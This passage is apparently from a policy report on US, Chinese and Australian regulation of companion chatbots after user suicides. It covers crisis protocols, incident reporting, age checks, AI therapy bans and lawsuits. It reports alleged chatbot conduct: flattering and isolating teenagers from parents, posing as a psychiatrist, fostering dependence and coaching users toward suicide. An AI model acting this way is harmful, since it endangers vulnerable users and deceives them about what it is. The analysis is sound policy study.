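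Thongbue Wongbandue's death is the clearest argument for notifying users that a chatbot is an AI, because he seems to have believed that "Big sis Billie" was a real woman. But according to Reuters, his chat already had a small AI label, which the chatbot's first few messages pushed off the screen. That supports JCOTS's recommendation of a notice that stays visible throughout the conversation.

California's break reminder also appears only after three hours. OpenAI says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, so a typical teenager would never see the reminder. The rule is meant for the few who use chatbots far more than that. Brooks averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks, so he would have seen several notices a day under New York's rule. He knew that ChatGPT was software,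 so a reminder to stop and sleep might have helped him more, but California requires those only for minors.

JCOTS recommends break reminders every two hours for users of all ages, and both of the Virginia bills it studied called for a notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human. The range of intervals suggests that legislators are guessing. California's new laws go beyond reminders by limiting chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). No published study appears to have tested whether any of these reminders shortens conversations or helps people in distress, and Campos-Castillo and Laestadius have argued that reminders could make some isolated users feel worse.

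### Crisis protocols

New York requires companies that offer AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 bars a company from running a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent it from producing suicidal content and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. ITIF lists seven more states with a similar approach.

The rule responds to cases like those of Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine, who told chatbots about their suicidal thoughts without any person stepping in. It should at least make chatbots offer help more often. JCOTS cites a 2025 test of 25 chatbots using simulated teenagers in crisis. General-purpose chatbots gave specific referrals to help 73.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for companion chatbots, so laws aimed at companion chatbots cover the products with the most room to improve.

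Showing that referrals save lives is much harder. Raine died even though, according to OpenAI, he had received many. A chatbot could also comply with the rule in one message and discourage a boy from talking to his mother in the next. SB 243 partly deals with this by covering harmful content as well as referrals, but the company still has to recognise the danger. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, some of the weaker models gave far fewer referrals when a user's distress was part of a delusion.

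Some proposals would require companies to involve another person when a user appears to be in crisis. Virginia's Senate Bill 796, which has not passed, would require a company to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. China's internet regulator published stricter draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

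Either rule would have done more for Peralta than a helpline number, provided the company had noticed what she wrote. But the numbers would be difficult to manage. Suppose that three million Virginians use ChatGPT in a given week, and that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI found among its users worldwide:

3,000,000 × 0.0015 = 4,500 people a week

Some of those calls would be false alarms, and many others would be about people in no immediate danger. A police officer at the door can make a crisis worse, and users who expect one may stop telling the chatbot anything. Limiting the duty to people who say they are about to act would mean fewer calls, and would still have covered Zane Shamblin's last messages.

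### Incident reporting

From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots have made. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

The first figures will be easy to misread. If a company reports twice as many referrals as the year before, its users may be in more distress, its software may detect distress better, or the software may be raising more false alarms. The figure also leaves out suicidal users who got no referral, and what else the chatbot told those who did.

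Virginia's SB 796 would provide more direct information about harm. A company that knew of a death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to its chatbot would have 15 days to report it to the state's attorney general. Each violation of the bill could bring a penalty of up to $50,000, and each day of non-compliance would count as a separate violation. The bill is not law, because the legislature sent it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study instead of passing it.

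If it became law, its effect would depend largely on how "linked" was interpreted. About 2,100 of ChatGPT's weekly users would probably die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect, so a company that reported every death after recent use would send the attorney general a great many unrelated cases, while one that waited for proof that the chatbot was the cause would report almost nothing. The clause also covers only incidents the company knows about, and families often find the chats first, as Raine's parents did. A workable definition might cover the death of any user who had discussed suicide with the chatbot in the previous month, whether or not anyone blamed the chatbot.

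JCOTS prefers that incident reports go to Virginia's health agencies, and it would have them include inappropriate chatbot replies to people in crisis. It also wants local mental health services to record crises associated with digital products, which would give the state evidence that doesn't depend on the companies.

A California law signed in September requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them and undergo an independent audit of whether they comply (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). If auditors can see how many children use a product and how many complain, they may be able to calculate complaint rates, which incident reports alone can't provide.

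### Limits on manipulative design

Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect in 2027, comes closest to a rule against steering. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from using manipulative techniques on minors. Examples include praising a child excessively to build attachment, imitating a romantic partner, acting hurt when the child wants to leave, and encouraging the child to keep secrets from parents or rely only on the chatbot for support.

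These examples closely match what families have alleged, such as ChatGPT's remark to Adam Raine about his brother. HB 2225 treats isolating a child as a problem in itself, which a crisis protocol does not. But it would not have covered Shamblin, who was 23.

A ban on praise that is "meant" to build attachment may be hard to enforce, because a company can train a chatbot to flatter people without intending to. Colorado's rule against giving out points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people chatting is easier to check, because it depends only on whether the company wrote such a feature. ITIF would prefer that companies give parents controls over such rewards, but this would leave out children whose parents never open the settings.

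In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) call rules of this kind "relational" because they address unhealthy relationships and not just forbidden messages. They argue that good regulation needs relational rules, restrictions on access and content ("locks and blocks"), and ways to hold companies accountable. They would add a broad duty of care, since no list of rules can anticipate every way a company might exploit a user's attachment. They are right that a list would leave gaps, but their proposal is also open to ITIF's objection that such duties would lead companies to avoid sensitive subjects altogether.

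Companies have reduced some of the behaviour these laws target in newer models, but OpenAI's experience with teenagers shows that writing a rule isn't enough. Under OpenAI's published rules, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. When the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the campaign group Common Sense Media, tested the teenage version in 2026 for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, ChatGPT still talked like a friend to testers who treated it like a person.

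### Restrictions on AI therapy

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that reserves therapy for licensed professionals, so a company may not offer it through a chatbot alone. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and, with a client's consent, for some supporting tasks, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada also regulates the use of AI in mental health care.

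One concern behind such laws is that people will trust a chatbot that sounds qualified. Pennsylvania alleges that a Character.AI chatbot called "Emilie" presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry". A ban on false claims to a licence is easy to justify because users lose nothing when a chatbot stops making them.

The Illinois law goes well beyond that and may exclude the wrong products. Despite Therabot's good trial results, a company could not offer it in Illinois as a substitute for a therapist. ChatGPT isn't sold as therapy, so people in Illinois can still confide in it, as the 29-year-old woman did with the ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. The law could increase the risk of harm if it moves people from specialised apps to general-purpose chatbots.

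No study appears to have measured whether this has happened. Researchers could compare Illinois with neighbouring states before and after August 2025, looking at which apps people use and how many people see a human therapist.

ITIF favours Utah's approach, in which licensed therapists help develop and review mental health chatbots, and companies test whether a chatbot poses any greater risk than a human therapist. Companies could probably test this for common outcomes such as worsening depression. Showing that a chatbot carries no greater risk of suicide would take an enormous trial, so the standard will partly depend on expert judgement of the chatbot's replies.

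### Age checks and bans for minors

New York's second chatbot law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s. They include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having sexual conversations. The attorney general can sue companies that break the law, and penalties include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

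Companies need to know which users are children before they can apply different rules to them. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. These requirements help adults without documents and limit what companies can keep, but they don't make the checks accurate.

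The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification. It would also make it a crime for companies to offer chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, while parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. Civil liberties and privacy groups consider parts of the bill too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

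The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act has advanced further, though it would do less. It would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, give minors information about crisis services and remind them to take a break after three hours. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority on 29 June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. A Senate committee advanced four rival proposals in August, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and several senators called the House package "toothless".

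The main disagreement is about a duty of care. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would make social media platforms responsible for preventing certain harms to minors, but the House package would not. According to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026), members of both chambers call this a red line. They had not compromised by 9 October, so neither the GUARD Act nor the KIDS Act was law.

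A weak federal law could also undo stronger state ones. The SAFE BOTs Act, which ITIF says became part of the KIDS package, originally would have blocked states from legislating on the same matters and ordered a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. If both provisions survive, Congress would pay for better evidence but block one of the best ways to produce it, which is to let states try different rules.

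Australia has relied more heavily on age checks. Since March 2026, its online safety code has required companion chatbot companies to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. Fraser and colleagues judge the code strong on restricting access and holding companies accountable, but weaker on addressing harmful relationships with chatbots. A teenager shielded from prohibited content might therefore still become dependent on a chatbot that says it misses them.

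The available evidence suggests that age checks are unreliable. Young people reportedly still get onto Character.AI despite its ban on open-ended chats for minors. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved them to its teenage version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Teenagers who lie about their age may be the ones who most want to avoid the safeguards.

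### What companies have done themselves

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT and receive alerts in some high-risk situations. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages from signals such as when they are active and what they talk about. ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August, and teenagers can't switch off its setting for reducing sensitive content.

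Other companies have taken similar steps. Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot only with a parent's permission, and says its safeguards stop it from acting as a companion to minors. Meta says parents can block AI characters or see which topics their teenagers discuss with the characters. JCOTS points out that the public has little information about how well such features work, and that companies often change them.

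The Youth AI Safety Institute's test is therefore valuable. Its researchers tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the teenage version launched. That version refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised, but missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the researchers thought it should have made. It also scored below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. The institute rated it an "unacceptable risk", and in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the project's leader recommends that teenagers don't use it.

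The most worrying result is that a parent's account received no alerts when testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from more than a dozen new accounts linked to it. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. A family that has switched on alerts will probably expect one the first time a child writes about suicide. However, OpenAI may want to avoid frightening parents over a single message, and parents who get too many false alarms may start ignoring them.

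A delayed alert might still have come in time for someone like Raine, who used ChatGPT for months. The controls didn't exist then, so nobody can say whether his parents would have linked their account to his, or whether he would have opened another account.

ChatGPT missed a quarter of referrals in the test, but researchers wrote the prompts, so it may not fail a quarter of real teenagers in crisis. Some results got worse after the teenage version launched, but other changes OpenAI may have made to ChatGPT in the same weeks could be the reason. The institute has interests on both sides, because its parent organisation campaigns for online safety and the institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests. None of this explains the missing alerts, which OpenAI or anyone with a few test accounts could check.

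### What the courts have decided

Courts can change companies' behaviour without a new law, by making them pay for harm or ordering them to alter a product. American courts have decided very little about chatbots so far.

In the best-known ruling, on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google continue. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies. Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she left open whether a language model's output is speech, because she found that the companies had not adequately explained why it would be.

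She also allowed claims under product liability law, which makes companies responsible for defective products. These claims could be about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not about the ideas it expressed. This gives other families a way around the defence that defeated lawsuits over songs and films. The line may be hard to draw for a chatbot, because its design determines what it says.

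Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell Setzer's death, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms they did not disclose. The settlements left the question about speech undecided.

State governments have brought their own cases. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports on the largest group of cases, which Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed in October. The table separates what courts or regulators have decided from what is still alleged.

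| Action | What has been decided | What is alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google | Most claims could proceed; the parties then settled | A defective app contributed to her son's death |
| Kentucky against Character.AI, January 2026 | No judgment known | The company uses deceptive and addictive design to hook minors |
| Pennsylvania against Character.AI, May 2026 | No judgment known | A chatbot posed as a psychiatrist |
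| Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026 | No judgment known | OpenAI's promotion of ChatGPT leads people to think it has clinical expertise |
| Eight states against OpenAI, October 2026 | No judgment known | ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide or violence |

Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, which resembles a central claim in the Raine case. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children, will keep improving them, and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may predate the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the missing alerts and referrals partly support that doubt.

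Florida and the eight states are relying on consumer protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A violation may be easier to prove than a wrongful death. A state that accuses OpenAI of misleading parents about safety can compare the company's advertising with its test results, and doesn't have to show that a particular teenager would have lived without ChatGPT. For the same reason, a victory would be little evidence of how many people chatbots have harmed. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that regulators can use such laws now, without waiting for legislatures to write new ones.

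The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law nationally. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit harm to children and warn families about the risks. The orders did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, though a subpoena does not establish that a company broke the law. The FTC can publish what it learns from inquiries like the 2025 one, which could give outside researchers their first comparison of how these companies test their chatbots.
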